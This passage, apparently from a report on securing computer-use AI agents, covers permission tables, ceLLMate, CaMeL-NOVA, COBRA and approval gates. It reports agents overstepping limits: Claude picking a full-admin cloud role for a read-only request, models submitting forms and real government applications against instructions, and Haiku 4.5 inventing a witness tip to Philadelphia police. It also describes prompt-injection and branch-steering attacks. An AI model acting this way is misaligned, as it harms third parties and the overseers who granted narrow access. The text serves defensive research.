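If one agent does the whole invoice task, all three conditions are present. The separate browsing contexts described earlier split the conditions between two agents, one that reads the invoice page and one that uses the bank. But the account number still has to pass between them, and it comes from a page the attacker can change. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in CaMeL, a system that fixes its plan before reading any outside content. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text substituted another ID, so the agent followed its approved plan but gave the wrong person access.

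### A permission table for the invoice

A policy for the bookkeeper's task could look like this:

| Resource | Read or write | Scope | Expiry | What the system refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Neither | The bookkeeper supplies the invoice link | No access to expire | Searching mail, reading password resets, sending messages |
| Invoice page | Read | The one page at that link | When the agent has recorded the amount and account number | Forms, downloads and other pages |
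| Past invoices | Read | This supplier's folder | When the account check is finished | Changes, deletion and other suppliers' files |
| Folder for new invoices | Write | One new file | When the file is saved | Overwriting or deleting anything |
| Bank site | Write | One payment of up to 4,200 euros to the supplier's registered account | When the bank confirms it, or at the end of the day | New payees, larger amounts, second payments and account settings |
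| Payroll folder | Neither | None | No access to expire | Everything |

These limits block both of the attacker's demands. The agent can't open the payroll files, and the bank row excludes the attacker's account.

The bank row is hard to enforce. The bookkeeper's ordinary login gives access to every function of the site, so the bank would have to impose the restriction. If the bank lets companies create an extra user with a payment limit and a fixed list of payees, the agent could use that login. Otherwise the payment needs some other check, either software that interprets the agent's clicks or the bookkeeper's approval.

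The values in the bank row also have to come from somewhere the attacker can't alter. If the agent copies the payee and the limit from the invoice page, the attacker can set both. The bookkeeper can instead take the account number from the bank's list of registered payees and the amount from the original order. This leaves the much smaller risk that the attacker could cause a payment to the right supplier for work that was never done. The payment couldn't exceed the limit, and the company would know whom to ask for the money back.

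For a single invoice, a bookkeeper who has looked up the payee and the amount has already done most of the job, and writing this table would take longer than making the payment. The effort makes more sense for regular work. A company that pays the same thirty suppliers every month can set up the folders, payees and limits once, then change only the amounts. An occasional task may be better done by hand, or with the agent restricted to reading.

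### How permissions widen in practice

Narrow policies tend to widen. In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one such rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so permission to run Python is in practice permission to delete files, read passwords or contact a server.

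Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The wording suggests all active users, in which case 48 of the 49.5 percentage points came from people whose rules allowed the agent to run any code. If the figures cover only users with rules, just under half of those users had rules that allowed this. The overall share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

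Many users took other shortcuts too. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures, from its own data, to argue for its automatic reviewer. The users were programmers, and some may have used broad rules inside a sandbox, where the rules do less harm. But office workers would have the same motive, because a broad permission ends an interruption immediately, while any harm is uncertain and comes later.

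Nothing in this arrangement prompts the user to revoke a permission. Anthropic's auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any code, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If permissions had an expiry date, the user would have to act to keep one rather than to remove it. SEAgent's exceptions are permanent, but they cover only the exact pattern the user approved, which is much narrower than permission to run Python.

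An agent can also widen permissions itself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role that gives full administrative control over the account. The automatic reviewer blocked it because the role did not match the request. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the request itself followed least privilege.

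A fixed limit on the roles an agent can assign would have prevented this mismatch without any judgement about what the user meant, whereas a reviewer that compares each role with the request might miss the next one. This matters because an agent that can grant administrator rights can grant them to an account it controls. A company that counts an agent's permissions should therefore include every permission the agent can grant. The case also shows that a model drafting a policy can choose too broad a permission even when the user has asked for a narrow one.

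### Whose identity the agent should use

Permissions belong to an identity, so a company also has to decide which identity the agent uses. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and describe it as "the unit of accountability". Anthropic presents it as an open question whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of its user that inherits the user's permissions.

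Letting the agent inherit the user's permissions is simpler. The company creates no new accounts, the agent can never do more than its user could, and its access ends when the user leaves the company. Inheritance also suits personal work, such as answering the user's own mail. But the agent receives all the access the user has accumulated, and any single task doesn't need most of it. Cutting off a compromised agent may also lock out the user.

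An agent with its own identity can start with no permissions and receive only a few. Its actions appear under its own name, and an administrator can disable it without affecting anyone else. But the company then has another account to manage, and that account can accumulate permissions over the years, as a person's does.

A separate identity also creates a risk when several people share an agent. Suppose a company gives one agent access to every department's files so it can help them all. An employee who can't open the payroll files could ask the agent to read them, and the agent's own permissions would allow it. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a colleague in place of the attacker. Ji and colleagues showed a version with two agents, in which a search agent that had no access to a door lock sent a request to the agent that did.

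One answer is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission to take it. The employee's request for the payroll would then fail because the employee lacks permission, and an injected request during the bookkeeper's invoice task would fail because the agent lacks it. The software has to identify reliably who made each request, which is difficult when agents pass work to one another.

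Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a blend of the agent's own identity and its user's permissions. Cowork already partly separates the agent's access from the user's. The session token for its virtual machine has reduced permissions, and Anthropic can cancel it without cancelling the user's access. This works because Anthropic controls both the virtual machine and the service that accepts the token. A bookkeeper's agent, however, has to use whatever identities the bank and the mail provider offer. Anthropic is calling for common standards that would let agents identify themselves across companies.

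Even when an agent has its own login, the logs show only which account acted. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank's log will show that the agent did it, but not whether the instruction came from the bookkeeper, a misread page or an attacker. To find out, the company also needs a record of what the agent read and what its user asked for.

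## Enforcing permissions when the agent acts by clicking

The permission table for the invoice allows the agent to make one payment of up to 4,200 euros to one registered supplier. If the agent paid by calling a named tool, software such as Progent could read the payee and the amount in the call and enforce that limit. A computer-use agent supplies only a screen position or some keystrokes, so the software first has to work out what the click or keystrokes will do.

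Suppose the bank's payment form has two buttons side by side. The agent presses "Save draft" with `click(412, 380)` and "Pay now" with `click(520, 380)`. Neither command contains an amount or a payee, but the first saves a draft that the bookkeeper can delete later, and the second sends 4,200 euros.

A rule that forbids clicks near the screen position of a bank's "Pay now" button would soon fail. If the bank adds a notice at the top of the page, "Pay now" and "Save draft" both move down. In a narrower window, "Pay now" might appear where "Save draft" used to be. On another page, a click at the same position might open a menu or delete a payee. The agent may also be able to submit the form by pressing Enter instead of clicking.

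Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. People write rules about payments and deletions, but the software enforcing them receives only screen positions and keystrokes. An agent that clicks has no layer of its own where requests carry more meaning, but ordinary computers do, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. An Android app, for example, has to ask the operating system for protected data, and the system can check the request then.

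Some researchers have tried to work around the gap by checking what a click causes instead of the click itself, and others by limiting the agent to a set of actions chosen before it sees the screen.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

When clicking a button on a website changes something on the server, the browser has to send the server a message. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built ceLLMate, a system that checks these messages. Most of them use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages and submit forms. An HTTP request specifies an address and a method, such as GET or POST, and can carry data. On GitLab, a POST request to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, no matter what the agent clicked or typed to send it.

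The bank's two buttons would also produce different requests. "Save draft" might send a POST request to `/drafts`, and "Pay now" might send one to `/payments` with the payee and the amount. Software that inspects the requests can distinguish the two actions even if the buttons move.

Checking requests also covers the different routes an agent can take to the same result. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent away from Hacker News by blocking the command that opens an address, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Both routes end in a request to Hacker News, so a check on requests covers both.

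ceLLMate works as follows:

1. A site's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches each security-relevant request to a named action. The bank's sitemap would list actions such as "save a draft", "make a payment" and "add a payee".
2. The developers, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, write policies for those actions. Each policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition, such as a maximum amount.
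3. The user describes the task. A language model works out which sites the task needs, selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each and fills in values such as the maximum. It sees only the user's request and the policies, so hostile text on a web page cannot influence it.
4. The user confirms or adjusts the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it.
5. While the agent works, a browser extension intercepts each HTTP request, looks up the matching action and applies the policy. It blocks requests to unrelated sites by default.

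The extension runs inside the browser and can read a request before the browser encrypts it. It therefore doesn't need the decrypting proxy described earlier, which can read every password that passes through it.

Some conditions depend on information that the request lacks. Amazon shows the total cost of an order on the checkout page, but the browser closes that page before it sends the order. The extension therefore uses the sitemap to find the total and keeps a copy. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the copy may be out of date. The prototype slows the agent down to reduce this risk, but a reliable solution needs help from the site, which could, for example, disable the order button until the total is correct.

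A maximum amount isn't enough either, because an agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two carts worth $49 each. ceLLMate can count matching requests and allow only the first. The permission table's limit of one payment would need the same counter.

### How ceLLMate performed

Meng and colleagues tested how well models select policies on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software version control. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in the policies' values was harder, and the models got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks that needed values.

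Some of the errors left out a permission the agent needed, which stops it from finishing the task, and others granted an unnecessary one. One model chose a policy for the shopping cart when asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist. ceLLMate relies on the user to notice such mistakes at the confirmation step.

To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts to carry out attackers' goals directly on GitLab, as if an attacker had already taken full control of the agent. The goals came from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, and included deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

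This result does not depend on how well a model resists prompt injection, so newer models do not make it obsolete. But each attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the system should block them all if the sitemap and policy are correct. The test mainly confirms that it does. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap's 51 entries by hand.

ceLLMate's checks add little delay. A series of 11 navigation steps took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate and 14.94 to 16.02 seconds with it, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. Longer sitemaps caused longer delays, but an agent usually spends much more time waiting for its model than for the checks.

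Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent an agent from misusing a permitted action. If the policy allows comments on GitLab, the agent could still post a harmful one. The policy for the invoice therefore has to fix the payee as well as the amount, and the bank's sitemap has to specify where the extension can find the payee in the request.

ceLLMate also leaves some traffic unchecked. It doesn't interpret messages sent over WebSockets, the connections that many sites keep open for live updates, and these messages often have formats that only the site's own software understands. It also assumes that the agent can't change the browser's settings, use its developer tools or open local files, and that no other extension interferes with its requests. An administrator can enforce much of this in a managed browser, but an agent that controls the whole desktop might break several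 of these assumptions.

The largest practical obstacle is the sitemap. If it omits an action or describes one wrongly, the user is no better protected than without ceLLMate. Meng and colleagues expect developers to write sitemaps because the work resembles documenting an API and protects their users. Banks may do so, but most sites have little reason to hurry. Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon offer agents named tools, and note that encrypted connections took about two decades to reach a majority of sites. Sitemaps could spread just as slowly.

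A company could still start before every site has a sitemap. An administrator could write one for just the bank the company uses to pay suppliers, then retest it whenever the bank changes its site. Like the permission table, this makes more sense for regular payments than for a single invoice.

### Chrome's limits apply to whole sites

Google already restricts agents in Chrome without help from websites. The Agent Origin Sets described earlier limit Gemini to sites relevant to the task and separate reading a site from acting on it. But once the task requires the agent to act on the bank's site, these sets don't distinguish "Save draft" from "Pay now" or "Add payee". ceLLMate could allow one payment to the supplier and refuse a new payee on the same page.

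Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, adds that Google simplified the first version to track only the sites where the agent could both read and act, because it wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still describes a limit on relevant sites and does not mention a separate read-only set.

Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Parker, the critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. If the planning model writes part of it, a hijacked planner could describe a payment as something harmless.

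Roesner and Kohlbrenner's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports the independent University of Washington experiments mentioned at the start, which took place in January and February 2026, soon after Google announced its design. Chrome with Gemini was one of the four browsers in which a successful injection could have exposed data from another site, though the researchers demonstrated a complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. They didn't establish whether Chrome's site limits were active in the version they tested, and Google may have changed it since. But their results are a reason not to treat the published design as proof of what Chrome enforced at the time.

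For now, an ordinary user can benefit from Chrome's limits on any site, whereas ceLLMate is a research prototype that needs a sitemap. A browser could use both, first checking whether the task needs a bank's site at all, then checking which requests the agent may send there.

### Why desktop applications are harder to check

A desktop program might not send any web requests. If the agent changes a supplier's account number in an accounting program on the bookkeeper's computer, the program may just write to a local database. The operating system can detect that the program wrote to a file, but not that the account number changed. Foerster and colleagues conclude that desktop applications and system dialogs have no equivalent of HTTP that a sandbox could intercept.

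Applications provide an accessibility tree, which describes their windows and controls for screen readers and similar aids. It lists each control's role, name, state and supported operations, as *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) explains. Software could use this information to interpret `click(520, 380)` as "press the button named Pay now". *Tactile* (2026) describes how an agent can sometimes activate the button directly, instead of clicking where the button may no longer be.

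However, the tree may leave out controls that an application draws itself, and items in a long list may be missing until they appear on the screen. Even a complete tree gives a button's name but doesn't show what the button does. A button named "OK" could close a help window or delete a year of invoices. On a web page, the site's owner chooses the names, so an attacker can give a dangerous button a harmless name.

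Guarding one button may achieve little if the agent can get the same result another way. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that needs permission to share a folder of code. The sharing dialog checks for permission, but a typed command shares the folder without a check. Similarly, an office agent blocked from using "Delete" in the file manager might remove the file from a terminal.

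Zhu and Wang propose listing every route to a protected effect, translating each into a common description and checking it against one policy. Approval then applies only to the route the agent named. If the agent switches from a dialog to a typed command, it has to ask again because the command may have different defaults. The system checks the details again just before the action takes effect, in case something has changed since approval.

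In their tests, a model system with 60 routes and 12 kinds of effect behaved as specified in all 3,464 recorded runs. Its guarantees cover only listed routes. Listing every route on an ordinary office computer would be a large job, and any software update could add an unlisted one.

It's often easier to avoid the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using structured calls where their meaning and permissions are adequate, and clicking only where necessary. If the bank accepts payments through an API, the agent can read the invoice on the screen but make the payment with a call that states the payee and the amount. If the accounting package has a web version, the company can have the agent use it, so a check on web requests covers more of the agent's work.

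### Planning before the agent sees the screen

The other approach works on desktop applications as well as websites. The dual-LLM pattern divides the work between two models, and CaMeL, the earlier system that fixes its plan before reading outside content, is one example of it. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use and named the result CaMeL-NOVA. It has three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. It never sees the screen.
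- The quarantined vision model looks at screenshots and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is. It can't change the plan.
- The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the plan line by line and uses the answers to choose among branches the planner has already written.

An ordinary agent decides on its next step after each screenshot. The planner in CaMeL-NOVA instead has to anticipate what the screen might show. Foerster and colleagues instruct it to observe the screen, verify a specific expectation about it, and only then act. A simplified plan for the invoice might look like this, with values from the bookkeeper in capitals:

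```
open_page(INVOICE_LINK)
screen = observe("Describe the page")
if verify(screen, "A cookie notice covers the page"):
    click(find("the button that closes the notice"))

amount = read_number("the total due")
if amount != ORDER_AMOUNT:
    stop("The invoice does not match the order")

open_page(BANK_PAYMENT_FORM)
screen = observe("Describe the page")
if verify(screen, "The bank is asking for a login"):
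    stop("Please log in to the bank")
elif verify(screen, "An empty payment form is open"):
    enter(find("the account number field"), SUPPLIER_ACCOUNT)
    enter(find("the amount field"), ORDER_AMOUNT)
    click(find("the button that makes the payment"))
else:
    stop("The bank's page was not as expected")
```

The vision model handles `observe`, `read_number` and `find`. For `verify`, a separate model call compares the description with the planner's expectation, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. If the invoice page contains an instruction to send out the payroll files, the vision model may treat it as legitimate. But the plan has no step that opens the payroll folder or sends a message, and the vision model can't add steps.

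The plan exists before the agent starts, so somebody can inspect it first. Separating planning from vision also helps with privacy. A company could run the vision model on its own computers and use an outside provider only for planning, so the provider would never receive a screenshot.

Real plans are much longer, because the planner has to prepare for pages and dialogs it can't see. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches in tests by Foerster and colleagues. Plans for AgentDojo, where agents call named tools, averaged 52 lines and about four branches. Roughly half of the steps in a computer-use plan were fallbacks that never ran.

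Some tasks don't allow such a plan. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to carry out whatever a supplier's email requests, the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read. If the planner could read it, an attacker could control the plan by sending a hostile email.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Most of the results depend on which tasks they counted and how many attempts the agent had.

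| Vision model and plan | Tasks | Solved in one attempt | Solved within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, without the planning method | 60 that UI-TARS had solved alone | 4 (6.7%) | 11 (18.3%) within three |
| UI-TARS, with the planning method | The same 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) within three |
| UI-TARS, with the planning method | All 339 that OSWorld scores automatically | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) within three |
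| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the planning method | 109 that Claude had solved alone | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) within five |

UI-TARS is a small open model built to operate computers. The planner doesn't see the screen in either of the first two rows, so comparing them measures the combined value of the `verify` step and the instructions to observe, verify and act. Without that step and those instructions, a single unexpected screen usually ruined the plan, and the agent succeeded only at short tasks such as changing a font size.

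The rise from 18.3% to 58.3% is large, but it was measured on 60 tasks that the unprotected agent had already solved in a single run. Even with three attempts, the protected agent failed about two in five of them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the protected agent, because the unprotected agent might also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again.

The result for all 339 tasks avoids that problem. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of them in one attempt (17.7%), against 51 (15.0%) with CaMeL-NOVA. The protected agent also had a much stronger model as its planner, which probably let it solve many tasks that UI-TARS could not do alone. Those gains would have offset other tasks that it lost, so the small difference probably understates the loss.

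Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA improved the performance of small open models by up to 19%. The 19% appears to come from comparing a 29.0% success rate within three attempts with a 24.4% success rate in one attempt. Both rates include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA did worse than UI-TARS alone.

The claim that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models is based on the last row of the table, where Claude had five attempts at each task and needed only one success. With a single attempt, the design retained 28.4%. The researchers also limited Claude to 15 steps per task when they chose the 109 tasks, which reduced its overall score without protection to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

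A success rate that allows five attempts can be reasonable for editing a document, if somebody can pick out the good version. For the bookkeeper's payments, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one, because a failed attempt might already have sent money to the wrong place, and a second attempt after an unnoticed success would pay the invoice twice.

On a subset of 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. Output tokens, which usually cost more, rose about 35-fold because the plans are long. Another design that Foerster and colleagues tested had the planner choose one step at a time without seeing most of the results. It solved about as many of the 60 tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

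The choice of planner made the biggest difference. On the 17 tasks, the best of nine planners completed 12 within five attempts and the weakest completed 4, while three vision models scored within about three percentage points of each other on the 60 tasks. The best planner was GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the same design would probably complete more tasks today. A better planner wouldn't help with a task whose steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read.

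### Controlling the actions and controlling the data

CaMeL-NOVA protects the control flow, which is the set of actions in the plan, their order and the conditions for each. Only the planner sets these, and it never reads anything an attacker wrote. The data flow is the information that passes through the plan, such as the amount on an invoice or the position of a button. It comes from the screen, and the design doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

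In the example plan, the account number comes from the bookkeeper. If the plan had instead read the number from the invoice page, the attacker could have replaced it without giving the agent any instruction, as happened with the front-door ID in the attack on CaMeL described earlier.

Screen data also determines which branch of the plan the agent follows. The plan stops if the vision model returns a total that differs from the one on the order, so a false reading can stop a legitimate payment or let a wrong invoice through. Foerster and colleagues use "branch steering" to mean attacks in which misleading screen content makes the agent take a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. The fake cookie notices described earlier work this way, because most plans for web tasks include a step to close cookie notices.

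Clicks make this worse because they have no fixed meaning. In a plan built from named tools, a line that reads a message can't send one, but a line that clicks a button can do anything that a click on that screen can do, because the vision model supplies the position. The plan guarantees that the agent will click only at the steps where the planner wrote a click, but not that each click will hit the intended button.

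Some harms remain difficult for an attacker to cause. Foerster and colleagues reason that one wrong answer from the vision model may be enough to send the agent to another website. Diverting a payment requires a task that already includes a payment and, in their analysis, at least two wrong answers that fit together. The bookkeeper's task does include a payment, so diverting one would be less difficult here than in a task such as editing a presentation.

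Foerster and colleagues tested checks on the vision model's answers. One compared the answers with the page's underlying structure, and another asked a second model to look at the same screen. Both missed some attacks and blocked some legitimate tasks. When the researchers made the checks stricter, the agent completed less work and attacks could still get through. The checks are also models, so an attacker who can mislead the vision model may be able to mislead them too.

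### Joining the plan to checks on web requests

A fixed plan can't establish what a click will do, and ceLLMate doesn't consider why the agent is sending a permitted request. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combine the two in a system named COBRA. It works as follows:

1. The planner writes a branching plan from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.
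2. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the agent starts.
3. A second model call, which also sees only trusted material, attaches limits to each branch. These specify which sites, actions and values the branch may use.
4. The interpreter runs the plan, and the vision model answers questions about the screen. COBRA checks those answers against the limits of the current branch.
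5. A modified version of ceLLMate checks each web request against the same limits. When the agent moves to another branch, permissions from the previous one end.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on STEER-Bench, their own set of 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers and warehouse logistics. On the cases that all the systems could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one protected only by a fixed plan. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA. On harmless tasks, COBRA succeeded 97% as often as the plan-only agent, so checking the requests lowered success only slightly beyond the reduction the plan had already caused.

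These figures show that a fixed plan alone is weak against attacks designed to steer it. The 0% is less informative about real use, because the researchers built the benchmark to exercise COBRA's own components. They also counted an attack as successful only when the agent took an action that the current limits should have forbidden, so making the agent choose the worse of two permitted suppliers would not count. Their attacker knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it.

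COBRA also inherits ceLLMate's dependence on sitemaps. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that explores a site and drafts a sitemap, which reduces the work, but the user still has to approve the result. COBRA can't control effects that don't travel over HTTP, so it wouldn't stop the agent from changing an account number in a desktop accounting package.

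For the invoice, COBRA would ask the bookkeeper for the supplier's account number before the agent opened the invoice page. With a sitemap for the bank, it would block any payment request with a different number, even if a misleading screen had led the agent to press the wrong button or fill in the wrong field. As with the permission table, the bookkeeper has to take the account number from a source the attacker can't alter. Otherwise the attacker could substitute their own number, and COBRA would allow payment only to that account.

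## Which actions a person should approve

Software can check that a payment stays below a limit, but it may be unable to determine whether the company owes the money. Someone who knows the business has to decide that, and the agent has to wait at an approval gate, which holds an action until a person allows it.

An agent that only notifies the person of an action doesn't wait for approval. By the time the bookkeeper reads "Payment sent", the attacker may have moved the money elsewhere. Reviewing the work afterwards is fine for a document, which the bookkeeper can correct, but too late for a payment. The person can also take control and do the step themselves, as users do when they type a password while the agent waits. If the person only approves the step, the agent still carries it out, so the person has to trust it to do what the approval prompt described.

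Something outside the model has to enforce the wait for approval. An agent trained to ask first will usually do so, but a compromised one may not. Software that checks web requests could hold the payment request until the bookkeeper answers.

### Five reasons to ask

An action may need a gate if it does any of the following:

- It can't be undone. The relevant loss is whatever remains after somebody has tried to repair the damage.
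- It affects other people, who may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it.
- It moves money. A bank can try to recall a transfer, but the recipient may already have emptied the account.
- It discloses sensitive data, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.
- It widens the agent's own permissions. Giving the agent another folder does no harm by itself and takes a moment to reverse. But the agent can then use the folder without asking, so the person is in effect approving every later use at once.

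Some actions are too dangerous for an agent to take even with a user's approval. For example, NVIDIA would not let users approve a coding agent's changes to the protected configuration files described earlier. Users would have to edit those files themselves. Otherwise, one careless click could undo the other protections. NVIDIA also wants companies to keep a list of critical files outside the workspace that no user can unlock.

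Below that level, NVIDIA would let the agent edit most of its workspace freely, allow a few listed exceptions, and refuse everything else unless a person approves it case by case. The bookkeeper's payroll folder would be on the list that nobody can unlock during an agent's task. The agent could file the new invoice without asking, but would need a person's approval for anything unforeseen.

### Drafts, invitations, deletions and small payments

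A draft email meets none of the five criteria, because the bookkeeper can correct it before sending it. A draft payment can be riskier, because in some companies one person enters payments as drafts and another releases them in a batch. If the second person releases the batch without looking, the agent's draft becomes a payment that nobody checked. Approval should therefore be required at release, and the approver needs to see each payment's details.

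An entry in the bookkeeper's own calendar affects nobody else unless it has guests. The calendar program usually emails guests immediately, and cancelling only sends them another message. A mistaken invitation to a colleague wastes a minute, so a notification is enough. An invitation to an outside address is more serious because its title, notes and attachments can carry data. An attacker who can't make the agent send an email might instead have it create a meeting with salaries in the notes and invite the attacker. Any approval requirement for outgoing email should therefore also cover invitations to outside addresses.

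A person can restore a deleted file from the recycle bin if they notice it is missing before the bin is emptied. Deleting one file therefore usually needs no approval, but emptying the bin does. Windows usually deletes files on network drives without putting them in the bin, so the approval gate has to check whether a copy will survive. The number of files also matters, because the bookkeeper could restore 500 invoices from the bin but might first waste a day working without them.

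Small payments can get past an approval gate that checks each one separately. If only payments above 100 euros need approval, an attacker can take 4,200 euros in 42 payments of 100 euros without triggering a prompt. The gate should add up the payments and require approval when the day's total would pass the limit. For a legitimate batch, one prompt with a list of payees and amounts is better than 42 prompts. Long lists are tedious to check, so new payees should come at the top.

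### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

In October 2026, Anthropic published a review of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

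On that account, Claude tried to follow the instruction but misjudged which click was final. Some websites show a summary page before they accept a form, and others accept it at once, so the button alone may not show whether a click is final. A gate that relies on the agent to recognise the last step can fail in the same way. Software could require approval before every click that sends part of a form, but a five-page form would then produce five prompts, four of them unnecessary. A sitemap like ceLLMate's could identify the final request and reduce the five prompts to one.

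In another evaluation, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the real website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times. An approval prompt would have helped only if it showed the web address. A person who saw just "Submit the form?" might well have agreed, because submitting a form was the task.

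Such forms create work for whoever receives them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) reported that an Anthropic agent had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote as a witness who remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not mentioned forms.

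The tip broke none of those rules, but it would still have needed approval under the criterion about other people, because detectives might have spent time looking for an invented suspect. Asking who will be affected can catch steps that nobody thought to put on a list of forbidden ones. However, software can recognise a login page much more easily than an effect on a police investigation, so a company might have to treat every form sent to an outside organisation as affecting other people, and then exempt the harmless ones, such as search boxes.

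The police department's own filter limited the damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that the department found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to police. The agent sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic's review did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later.

Anthropic has cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Requiring human approval would have been impractical in those evaluations. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) explains that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, and no one could carefully check so many submissions. An office agent sends far fewer forms, usually for someone who knows what each one is for.

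### What current products ask about

Christodorescu and colleagues note that approval for sensitive actions is already a common safeguard. Products ask for it at different points. As described earlier, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks about new sites, bookings and payments, and Claude Cowork asks about each desktop app. In Google's design for agentic browsing, the user confirms before the agent sends a message or form, according to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026).

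Some products ask a person only whether the agent may use an app or a site. They need a separate approval step for consequential actions such as payments, because granting access doesn't approve each action. A rule that required approval only for bookings and payments would miss the police tip, which involved no payment, but a rule for messages and forms would cover it.

A well-chosen approval prompt can still fail if the user answers it wrongly. Christodorescu and colleagues classify 11 attacks on agents by the security principles each attack violated, and mark the human as a weak link in two. One of those two was a prompt injection against Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in 2025.

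### Weighing the benefit against the cost of asking

A simple rule can help to decide whether a prompt is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss that nobody could recover, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these values precisely. Suppose an $8,000 payment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the money would be unrecoverable, and the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing an error, which is low but realistic. The expected benefit of asking is 0.005 × 0.136 × $8,000 = $5.44. At $40 an hour for the reviewer's time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about eight minutes.

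If the company could recover all but $50 of the money, the benefit would fall to 3.4 cents, less than the cost of even a few seconds of attention. Irreversibility therefore matters a great deal in deciding where to require approval. If a clear comparison raised the chance of noticing an error to 90%, the benefit of asking about the $8,000 payment would rise to $36.

An attacker makes the calculation less reliable. Ordinary mistakes are spread over all kinds of payments, but an attacker prefers large ones and tries to make them look normal, which raises *L* and lowers *d*. The average chance of error is also misleading when a payment has a specific warning sign. A payment to an account the company has never used is much more likely to be wrong than the average payment, so the agent should ask about it even when the amount is small.

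The rule also treats each prompt separately, although people get used to prompts. NVIDIA warns that users who must constantly approve actions may start approving risky ones without reviewing them. A needless prompt therefore lowers *d* for every later prompt.

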